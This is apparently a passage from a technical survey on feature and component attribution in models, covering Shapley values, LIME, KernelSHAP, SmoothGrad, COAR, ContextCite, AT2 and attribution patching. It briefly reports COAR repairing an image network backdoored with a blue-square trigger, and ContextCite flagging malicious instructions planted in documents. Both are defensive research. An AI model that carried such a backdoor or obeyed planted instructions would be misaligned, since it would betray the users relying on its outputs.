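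#### The case for conditional values

Supporters of the conditional version object that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible inputs. Combining one person's height with another's weight may produce someone two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms. A linear model has the same slopes there as anywhere else, but a nonlinear model's output there may have little to do with its output for real people.

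Giving credit to features a model does not read can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which they left out of the model, received no interventional credit but did receive conditional credit because it correlates with the features in the model. Conditional credit could also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a protected attribute that its designers excluded, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis could too.

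They think the choice depends on the application, and they tested this on the earlier examples of the loan applicant and the biologist. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their means one after another, starting from the top. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This was expected because, for a linear model, this ranking starts with the feature whose replacement changes the prediction most.

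For the biologist, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. The lasso had often picked a correlated gene instead of the true cause, and conditional values spread the credit within the group, so the true cause received some of it.

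Changing the model had much the same effect. Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, and the interventional ranking then recovered more of the causal genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that conditional values require a model of how all the features depend on one another. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

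#### Causal links between features

Neither version uses information about which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes to include it, so that setting a feature also changes the features it causes. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues apply this idea to gradients in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026). If a protein regulates a gene and the model uses only the gene's activity, their method gives the protein credit for its indirect effect. They acknowledge that using dependencies between features remains contested, but defend it when the goal is to understand the process that generated the data.

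Chen and colleagues seem right that which kind of Shapley value to use depends on the goal. Interventional values are appropriate for someone who will edit the features of a fixed model, because editing one latent doesn't change the others correlated with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that any paper reporting Shapley values state which version it computed.

### Edits outside the observed data

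Correlation is an extreme problem when some combination of features never varies at all. To put numbers on the two-prompt example from the previous section, suppose that the activations are (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the outputs are 2 and 4. The outputs fit the function $F(h) = h_1 + 1$. They fit

$$F_t(h) = h_1 + 1 + t\,h_2$$

equally well, for any number $t$, because $h_2$ is zero on both prompts. Steering by 0.5 along the second coordinate changes the output by $0.5t$, which could be anything. Every correlation, probe coefficient or significance test computed from the two prompts is the same for every $t$, so none of them can tell us even the sign of the effect.

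Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Let $V$ be the set of directions that we can build by adding and scaling differences between observed activations. In the example, $V$ is the horizontal axis. For any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $h^{(1)}$, define

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h^{(1)})$$

This function has the same outputs as $F$ on all the observed data, but the average first-order effect and the average actual effect of an intervention both change by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ along that part to give either average any real value, so the data do not constrain them.

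With $n$ distinct prompts, $V$ has at most $n - 1$ dimensions, while a language model's activations have thousands of coordinates at each token. In the prompt groups that Guo and colleagues used for evaluation, $V$ had at most 10 dimensions, and typically almost all of a steering edit lay outside it. They caution that the activations might not be confined to so few dimensions if there were more prompts.

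Keeping the edit inside $V$ wouldn't guarantee that the observed outputs determine its effect either. On the inputs −1 and 1 from the cubic example, $x^3$ has the same outputs as $x$ but three times the gradient.

The result requires that adding a linear function to a possible model gives another possible model. For example, someone who knew in advance that the output depended only on $h_1$ could rule out every $F_t$ except the one with $t = 0$. Access to the network's parameters is a much more practical source of extra information, because it lets a researcher compute the gradient in any direction on a given prompt, including directions in which the data never vary.

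### The three-term identity

Given the gradients, Guo and colleagues can split the regression's error into three parts. Their theorem covers regression on several features, but the one-feature version is easier to follow.

Let $h$ now contain the activations at all the token positions that an intervention might edit, and let the regression read the feature $s = d \cdot h$. Its coefficient is $\beta = \text{Cov}(s, F)/\text{Var}(s)$. The identity also needs the following quantities:

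- $\Delta(h)$ is the edit on a given prompt, and $\bar{u}$ is its average over prompts.
- $\gamma$ is the average gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla F(h)]$.
- $k = d \cdot \bar{u}$ is the average change that the edit makes to the feature.
- $v = \text{Cov}(h, s)/\text{Var}(s)$ is the feature's activation pattern. It gives the amount by which each coordinate of $h$ tends to be higher when $s$ is one unit higher.

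The regression implies an average change of $\rho = k\beta$. The average first-order effect is $\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)]$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

$$\alpha = \bar{u} \cdot \gamma + \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(h) - \bar{u}) \cdot (\nabla F(h) - \gamma)\big]$$

Adding and subtracting $k\,v \cdot \gamma$ in the regression's prediction gives

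$$\rho = k(\beta - v \cdot \gamma) + k\,v \cdot \gamma$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ from $\rho$ then gives the identity:

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{k(\beta - v \cdot \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(k\,v - \bar{u}) \cdot \gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(h) - \bar{u}) \cdot (\nabla F(h) - \gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

#### The Stein residual

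This term measures the gap between the regression slope and the slope that the average gradient implies for the same movement of the activations. It is zero if the model is linear. By Stein's lemma, it is also zero if the activations are jointly Gaussian and vary in every direction.

#### The omitted-variable term

When $s$ is higher in the data, the coordinates that correlate with it also tend to change, as described by $v$. The edit changes only the coordinates in $\bar{u}$. The term multiplies the difference between these two changes by the average gradient. For a linear model with two features and an edit to $x_1$ alone, it reduces to $w_2\,\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2)/\text{Var}(x_1)$ per unit of edit, which is the bias derived at the start of this section.

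This term is zero if the movements match, or if they differ only in directions to which the model is, on average, insensitive. For steering along $d$, the movements match when $s$ is uncorrelated with every perpendicular direction. The pattern $v$ always lies in $V$, so any part of the edit outside $V$ appears in the difference. Only the gradient can show how much that part matters, because observed data cannot.

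An edit can apply only to tokens that the regression doesn't use. Suppose the regression uses only the last token, and a latent fires on the word "Turkey" in the middle of each prompt but never on the last token. Ablating the latent doesn't change $s$, so $k = 0$ and the regression predicts no effect, however much the model relies on the latent.

#### The edit-gradient covariance

Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so this term is zero. Under zero-ablation, the term is the covariance left out by multiplying the averages in the earlier example of a rarely active latent.

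Suppose a latent fires with value 1 on 10% of prompts, and the gradient with respect to it is 2 on those prompts and 0 elsewhere. Ablating the latent has a first-order effect of −2 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so the average effect is −0.2. The average edit is −0.1 and the average gradient is 0.2, so their product is −0.02. The covariance between the edit and the gradient accounts for the remaining −0.18.

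For an edit at one token, Guo and colleagues give the size of the covariance relative to the product of the averages as

$$|\text{corr}(a, g)| \times \text{CV}(a) \times \text{CV}(g)$$

where $a$ is the latent's activation, $g$ is the gradient along its direction, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. In the example, the correlation is 1 and both coefficients of variation are 3, so the covariance is nine times the product. If the latent fired on 1% of prompts with the same gradients, it would be 99 times the product.

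#### Worked examples

Guo and colleagues illustrate the terms with three small models, $x^3$, $x_2$ and $x^2/4$. The table adds the actual effect of each edit and a fourth model, $F = 2ab$. In this model, latents $a$ and $b$ both fire with value 1 on the same 10% of prompts, which produces the gradients just described. The regression uses $x$, $x_1$ or $a$ as its input, depending on the model.

| Model and data | Edit | Regression ρ | First-order effect α | Stein residual | Omitted-variable term | Edit-gradient covariance | Actual average change |
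|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$, with $x$ equal to −1 or 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2$, with $x_1 = x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2/4$, with $x$ equal to 0 or 2 | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $2ab$, with $a = b$ | Set $a$ to 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.2 |

For $F = 2ab$, none of the terms is zero, but they cancel and the regression is exactly right. Large individual terms therefore don't imply a large gap. Guo and colleagues did find a large gap in their language-model experiments, where the omitted-variable term and the Stein residual were each comparable in size to the coefficient.

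### Assumptions and limits of the identity

The identity is exact, but only when the output is a fixed function of the activations and the intervention adds its edit to those activations, keeping the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The regression's target must also be the output that the intervention changes, apart from a linear rescaling and noise that averages zero for any given activations. The identity doesn't apply to a probe fitted to human labels, or to whether the answer was correct, unless the researcher refits the probe to the output.

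The remaining technical conditions are that the function has a continuous gradient and does not grow too fast, that the feature varies, and that the activations, edits and gradients have finite variances. The identity needs neither a large sample nor Gaussian data, so it holds for three prompts as well as for a whole population.

The identity compares the regression with the first-order effect, which may itself be a poor estimate of what the intervention does. For $F = x^2/4$ in the table, the regression predicts the actual average change of −0.5 exactly, while the first-order effect is twice as large. The identity still attributes the whole difference to the covariance, as an error in the regression's prediction. One has to run the intervention to find out which of the two is more accurate.

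Guo and colleagues note that even an accurate estimate of an intervention's effect doesn't show that a latent is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or that the latent is necessary for it. If two latents each suffice to produce an answer, ablating either one alone may not change the answer.

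## Regressions fitted to perturbed inputs and ablated components

A researcher who can intervene on a model can also choose the data for the regression. The usual procedure is to take one input, switch its features on and off at random, run the model on each resulting input, and regress the output on indicators for which features were on.

Let $z_j$ be 1 if feature j keeps its value in a run and 0 if the researcher ablates it, and let $F(z)$ be the resulting output. If an independent coin flip sets each switch, the regression coefficient for a large number of runs is

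$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j = 0] = \mathbb{E}_{z_{-j}}\big[F(z_j = 1, z_{-j}) - F(z_j = 0, z_{-j})\big]$$

where $z_{-j}$ stands for all the other switches. The first step holds because the slope on a binary variable is a difference between two means. The second holds because the coin flips give the other features the same distribution in both groups, as in a randomised trial. The coefficient is therefore an average causal effect on the model: the effect of keeping feature j instead of ablating it, averaged over random settings of the rest. It is already in units of output, so it serves as a score without further multiplication.

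Randomly setting features to zero removes the error that identical features caused. If $F = x_2$ and both features equal 3, setting $x_1$ to zero never changes the output, so the regression gives $x_1$ a coefficient of 0 and $x_2$ a coefficient of 3.

Fitting the regression to perturbed inputs also helps with the sentiment model $F = 2a - 4ab$. For the review "good", praise is the only feature to switch, and its coefficient of 2 equals the effect of removing it, whereas the dataset regression gave praise a score of 0. For "not good", the model outputs −2 with both features, 2 with praise alone, 0 with negation alone and 0 with neither. The coefficients are 0 for praise and −2 for negation, although removing praise raises the output by 2 and removing negation raises it by 4. The regression still averages over an interaction, but it does so across altered versions of this review instead of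 across other reviews.

### LIME

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain the predictions of any classifier. For an image, the switches turn patches of similar pixels on and off. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, set out the version for tables of numbers:

1. Cut each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins.
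2. To make a new sample, pick a bin at random for each feature and draw a value from a Gaussian restricted to that bin.
3. Run the model on the sample.
4. Set $z_j = 1$ if the sample's value of feature j falls in the same bin as the original input's, and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat many times and fit a weighted regression of the outputs on the $z_j$.

With $x$ as the input to explain and $x^{(i)}$ as the samples, the fit minimises

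$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( F(x^{(i)}) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_j^{(i)} \Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta), \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left(\frac{-\lVert x^{(i)} - x \rVert^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the coefficients small or sets some of them to zero. The bandwidth $\nu$ determines how local the explanation is. A sample at distance $\nu$ from the input has weight 0.61, and one at distance $3\nu$ has weight 0.01. If the bandwidth is very large, the regression is fitted to the model's behavior as a whole. If it is very small, almost all the weight falls on samples in the same bins as the input, where every $z_j$ is 1, so the regression has little variation from which to estimate the coefficients.

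### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression and replaces the distance-based weights with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. With $d$ features and $|z|$ of them switched on, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

and the method minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z) \Big( v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_j \phi_j z_j \Big)^2$$

where $v(z)$ is the model's expected output when only the switched-on features are known. The weight is infinite when every feature is on or every feature is off. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, these two cases act as constraints, which force the fit to be exact with no features and with all of them. The scores then add up to the difference between those two outputs. Software can approximate the constraints with a large finite weight, such as the million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*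 (2024) mentions.

The other weights are largest for runs that keep nearly all or nearly none of the features. With ten features, a run that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a run that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. For "not good", the constraints require an intercept of 0 and scores that add up to −2. The two remaining runs have equal weight, and the best fit gives scores of 0 for praise and −2 for negation, the same as with coin flips.

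With three features, the choice of weights can change the scores. Suppose the output is 1 only if all three features are on, so $F = z_1 z_2 z_3$. A regression on equally weighted runs gives each feature a coefficient of 1/4, because the other two are both on in a quarter of the runs. With all three on, its fitted value is 0.5, but the actual output is 1. KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/3 and fits that output exactly. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the Shapley weights and LIME's usual weights divided nonlinear effects among features quite differently.

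Thirty features have about a billion combinations of switches, so in practice researchers run the model on only a sample of them. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) draws combinations with probability proportional to their weights and always includes the two extremes, all on and all off. According to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the regression then needs fewer model runs for a given accuracy than directly averaging over random orders of the features. Sampling introduces bias and variance, and later work derived explicit formulas for them and an unbiased alternative. More runs reduce this error, but researchers must still choose how $v(z)$ fills in the missing features, which determines whether the Shapley values are conditional or interventional.

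### What LIME recovers from a linear model

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients that tabular LIME gives when the model is linear, $F = w_0 + \sum_j w_j x_j$. They assume Gaussian samples with the same variance for every feature, many samples, and no penalty. Their formula is equivalent to

$$\beta_j = w_j \, (m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}})$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature j over samples in the input's bin and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the weighted average over the other samples. LIME therefore recovers each weight only up to a multiplier, which differs between features. A feature with a weight of zero gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, so the method doesn't invent dependencies.

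For a standard Gaussian feature with a weight of 1, four bins, and a bandwidth so large that all samples count equally, LIME's coefficient is 1.69 if the input lies in the top bin, 0.43 in the next one, and −0.43 and −1.69 in the lower two. The gradient is 1 in all four bins. In this setting LIME behaves like a coarse centred contribution, because it compares the input's bin with the rest of the distribution.

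The bandwidth can badly distort the multiplier. The weighted samples centre on a point between the feature's mean and the input's value, and a smaller bandwidth moves this point towards the input. If the point reaches the middle of the bin, the multiplier is zero and the feature drops out of the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg tested $F = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ with eight irrelevant features. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At 0.53, $x_2$ dropped out, although the model depends on it as strongly as on $x_1$.

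The formula also implies that the coefficient's sign can flip as the bandwidth shrinks. For the standard Gaussian feature with a weight of 1 and an input of 0.6, the coefficient is 0.43 at a very large bandwidth, 0.05 at a bandwidth of 1 and −0.25 at 0.5. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying much on the size of the coefficients. They also show that the surrogate's prediction at the input is generally wrong, even though the model is linear. They expect worse behaviour on more complicated models, though the coefficients roughly followed the theory in a test on a nonlinear model of house prices.

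### LIME with Gaussian noise, and SmoothGrad

Much of this instability comes from the bins. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input and regresses the model's output on the noisy values themselves. The paper compares C-LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

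The two have the same expectation because of Stein's lemma. Let $a = x + \epsilon$, where the noise $\epsilon$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The slopes of a regression on $a$, in the limit of many samples, are

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(a, F(a))}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F(a)]$$

and the right-hand side is the definition of SmoothGrad. SAE latents don't meet the lemma's Gaussian condition, but here the researcher generates the noise, so the condition holds by design.

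The equality requires both methods to use the same noise and the model to have no jumps. The regression must include an intercept, weight all samples equally and have no penalty. Replacing the noisy values with zeros and ones, as tabular LIME does, also breaks the equality.

For $F = x^3$ at $x = 1$, both methods give $3 + 3\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. This is 3.03 at $\sigma = 0.1$, close to the gradient of 3, and 6 at $\sigma = 1$. The noise level sets the size of the neighbourhood over which both methods average the gradient, so its role is clearer than that of LIME's bandwidth.

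SmoothGrad and C-LIME can differ a lot with finitely many samples. For a linear model with 1,000 features, SmoothGrad is exact after one gradient, while C-LIME's regression needs at least 1,001 runs of the model. C-LIME is more reliable in a small sample if the model has a narrow ramp like the earlier one, and it doesn't need access to gradients.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP, too, as a local approximation, defined by the type of simple model, the distribution of perturbations and the measure of error. In this framework, a regression on small Gaussian perturbations estimates a gradient, and a regression on binary switches estimates the effects of ablations.

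### COAR: ablating the model's components

The same regression can score parts of the network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR ("component attribution via regression") in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. A component might be a convolutional filter in an image classifier or a row of a weight matrix in a language model. For a single input, COAR ablates a random subset of components by setting their weights to zero, records the margin (the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer), and repeats this many thousands of times. It then regresses the margin on binary variables indicating which components were ablated.

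To test the fit, they ablated new random subsets and correlated the actual margins with the regression's predictions. The table gives the average correlation when the test ablated the same fraction of components as the training runs.

| Model and dataset | Components | Fraction ablated | Forward passes per example | Correlation on held-out ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
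| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

A linear surrogate thus predicts a good part of the variation in a very nonlinear system. For ResNet-50, a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to about 42% of the variance. Correlation does not measure errors in scale, so the predicted changes could all be too large or too small by the same factor.

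On the image models, Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four baselines. One ablates each component separately and adds up the effects. Another estimates those effects with a first-order approximation in the weights, much as attribution patching does for activations. The other two adapt integrated gradients. For ResNet-50, COAR reached a correlation of 0.65. The best baseline was the sum of single ablations, at 0.34, so all three gradient-based methods scored lower than that.

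However, the test favours COAR because it removes 1,136 filters of ResNet-50 at once, as in the regression's training data, while the baselines describe the intact network. The effect of removing one filter can be measured exactly by ablating it. The result shows that first-order effects in the intact network don't add up to the effect of a large random ablation, but not that COAR would beat a gradient at predicting the effect of removing one filter.

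COAR's other drawback is that it needs tens of thousands of forward passes per example. Shah and colleagues found that it still beat the single ablations on ResNet-50 with a fifth of the runs. That is 20,000 runs, slightly fewer than the 22,720 needed to ablate every filter separately.

The scores were also used to choose deliberate edits, a harder test than predicting the effects of random ones. Ablating eight filters of ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting its overall accuracy. Another network had been tampered with so that a small blue square made it misclassify images as aeroplanes. Ablating 25 of its components raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

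### ContextCite: removing sentences from the context

Later in 2024, an overlapping group applied the approach to the text in a language model's prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) aims to find which sentences of a supplied document led a model to write a particular statement. In each run, the method deletes each sentence with probability one half, then measures the probability that the model would still produce the original statement.

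The regression predicts the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. Effects that interact on the probability scale can be additive on the log-odds scale. Suppose the odds of the statement are 0.01 when two sentences are removed, and each sentence multiplies them by ten. Restoring the first sentence raises the probability from about 0.01 to 0.09, and restoring the second raises it to 0.5, but each adds the same amount, $\log 10$, to the log-odds.

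ContextCite uses between 32 and 256 runs, far fewer than COAR. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't identify 98 coefficients from 32 runs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

ContextCite was evaluated on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. One measure was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of held-out random deletions. The other was how far the statement's log-probability fell when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. With only 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the baselines, which included a gradient method, attention weights and textual similarity.

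The gradient baseline was weak, though. It scored each sentence by the size of the gradient with respect to its tokens, ignoring signs, so it couldn't distinguish a sentence that supports the statement from one that makes it less likely. It also didn't multiply the gradient by the change an edit makes to the input. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well a first-order estimate predicts the effect of deleting a sentence.

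Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in documents. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

### AT2: one surrogate for many predictions

LIME, COAR and ContextCite all start again for every prediction. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit a single surrogate across a dataset and use it to score new examples. Their method, AT2, relies on attention weights, which determine how much each attention head in a language model draws on each earlier token. The score of source i, such as a token or a sentence, is

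$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, A_{lh}(i)$$

where $A_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that head h in layer l pays to the source while the model writes the statement. The coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are the same for every example. The researchers choose them so that the summed scores of the sources left in the prompt correlate as closely as possible with the measured log-odds, over 2,000 training examples with 32 random ablations each.

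Training takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs 32 runs per example, so it reaches the same total after roughly 2,000 examples. Once the model has produced its attention weights, computing the scores takes less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model, AT2 performed about as well as per-example regressions with many ablations. It consistently beat a plain average of the attention weights and a gradient baseline, which again used unsigned gradients. AT2 worked about as well when its training examples came from a general dataset as when they came from the task itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see AT2 as part of a wider effort to spread the computation for attribution across many examples, in which other researchers train a fast model to imitate a slow method such as Shapley values.

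Like a centred contribution, AT2 combines coefficients fitted to a dataset with values from one input. But AT2's coefficients are fitted to the results of ablations, whereas a centred contribution's are fitted to outputs on ordinary inputs. AT2's success suggests that fitting one set of coefficients to a whole dataset isn't necessarily a problem if the target is the result of an intervention. However, the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ don't measure the effects of ablating attention heads. AT2 doesn't switch heads on and off at random, so the regression can split weight between two heads that attend to the same tokens, or shift it from one to the other, as with correlated features in an ordinary regression.

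### Perturbed inputs unlike real data

Switching features independently breaks their correlations by creating combinations that the data never contain. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, and the model is

$$F = x_2 + 5x_1(1 - x_2)$$

On every real input, the second term is zero and the output equals $x_2$. To explain the input (1, 1), a regression on random switches also runs the model on (1, 0), where the output is 5. The coefficients are 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$. They correctly describe the average effects of the switches, but they depend mostly on (1, 0), which never occurs in use.

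Gradients have the same problem. At (1, 1) the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is −4, because changing $x_2$ alone also moves the input away from the data. Filling in plausible values restores the correlations that the switches removed. Another solution is to switch the two features together, which gives the pair a coefficient of 1. Switching image patches or whole sentences instead of single pixels or words works similarly, although deleting a sentence can still leave a later "he" with nobody to refer to.

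Ablating components raises the same concern. Shah and colleagues stress that setting a component's weights to zero doesn't simply remove it, because doing so pushes later activations outside their usual range. They also tried halving a component's activations, which changes the network less. In ResNet-18, the resulting scores were similar to the originals and also predicted the effects of setting weights to zero. This is some evidence that the results don't depend entirely on one choice of ablation.

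Unrealistic states are sometimes worth testing. For example, someone who plans to ablate a component needs to know how the network behaves without it, even if ordinary prompts never produce that state.

### Ablation rate, noise and interactions

The fraction of features ablated determines what the coefficients mean. The table gives the coefficient of each feature in two models that each have two features. The first model outputs 1 only when both features are present, and the second outputs 1 when either is present.

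| Chance of ablating each feature | Both necessary | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a 50% ablation rate, the two models have identical coefficients, and the linear fit explains two thirds of the variance in both. The coefficients alone therefore can't show whether the features depend on each other or back each other up. At 5%, the coefficients are close to the effects of single ablations, so they clearly separate the two cases but don't reflect that removing both backups would change the output.

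COAR's results depend on the ablation rate in the same way. Shah and colleagues trained regressions on ResNet-50 with either 5% or 10% of the filters ablated. The 5% regressions predicted light ablations best, and the 10% regressions did better on heavier ones. For ResNet-18, the correlation for regressions trained at 10% fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when the test ablated 12.5%, and to 0.68 at 15%. Researchers should therefore choose a rate close to that of the intervention they care about.

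A low ablation rate keeps the network closer to normal operation but makes the coefficients noisier. A switch that is off in 5% of runs has a variance of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for one that is off in half of them. If the residuals are equally large, the lower rate needs about 5.3 times as many runs for the same precision. More runs reduce this error, but not the bias from correlated features in observed data.

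More runs don't help a linear surrogate capture interactions, because it has no term for them. Adding a product $z_1 z_2$ to the regression would fit both models in the table perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 when both features are necessary and −1 when either is sufficient. But a document of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs of sentences, and ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters. Shah and colleagues suggest trying decision trees or other nonlinear surrogates. These could capture some interactions without a separate term for each pair, but they would be harder to summarize as one score per component.

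## When gradients fail to predict the effect of an intervention

So far, regression scores have mostly compared poorly with gradients, but a gradient can predict the effect of a large edit less accurately than a regression slope.

### The remainder after the first-order effect

For a smooth model, the effect of an edit $\Delta$ is exactly

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) = \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x) + \int_0^1 \Delta \cdot \big[\nabla F(x + t\Delta) - \nabla F(x)\big]\, dt$$

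The integral is the remainder that the first-order effect leaves out, and its size depends on how much the gradient changes along the edit. In the toy model $F = x^2$, zero-ablation moves $x$ from 3 to 0, and the gradient falls steadily from 6 to 0. The average gradient is 3, which is 3 lower than at the start, so the remainder is −3 × −3 = 9. Adding this to the first-order prediction of −18 gives the true change of −9.

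Large edits give the gradient more room to change, but some parts of a language model, such as attention, can produce a large remainder even for a moderate edit. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, which is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of −6, the weight is 0.0025 and the slope is about the same. The gradient therefore predicts that raising the score by 8 will add about 0.02 to the weight, but it actually adds 0.88. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6 here.

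Normalization, the repeated rescaling of a language model's activations to a standard size, causes a different problem. Suppose the output is the first coordinate of a vector divided by the vector's length. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, −3) raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.8. Both vectors have length 5, so the divisor is the same, but the gradient extrapolates from how the divisor begins to change as the vector moves away from (3, 4). Treating the divisor as a constant gives the correct rise of 0.2. Kramár and colleagues report that Nanda recommends doing so when patching large components, because activations from two prompts tend to have similar lengths even when they point in different directions.

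### Two features that saturate the output

With a threshold, the gradient can be zero for features that jointly determine the output. Let

$$F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

At (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Small changes to either feature have no effect, so the gradient is zero. Setting one feature to zero also has no effect, because the other keeps the output at 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output by 1.

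Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each feature a score of 0.5, because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. A regression on independent switches, each on half the time, gives the same scores, because the average output is 1 when $x_1$ is on and 0.5 when it is off.

The table compares the predictions at (1, 1) with those at (0.6, 0.6), which is just above the threshold. Both methods also give scores of 0.5 there.

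| Input | Features set to zero | Actual change | Gradient times edit | Prediction from integrated gradients or the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | $x_1$ only | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Both | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | $x_1$ only | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | Both | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The regression is more informative here, because the gradient alone would suggest that neither feature matters. However, the regression wrongly predicts the effect of removing one feature at (1, 1), which the gradient predicts correctly. As in the earlier comparison at a 50% ablation rate, scores of 0.5 also don't show whether the features can substitute for each other or are both necessary.

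### What attribution patching misses

An early test on language models found only loose agreement between attribution patching and activation patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared their scores for the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interpreted as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation would also give a slope of 0.52. The slope therefore reflects scatter more than consistent overestimation. The gradient did overestimate the effect of one outlying connection, where the output changed less steeply as the edit progressed.

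Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturated attention. To handle saturation, they swap in the new query or key, recompute the attention weights exactly, and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is almost zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the gradient once per layer, each time blocking the route through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

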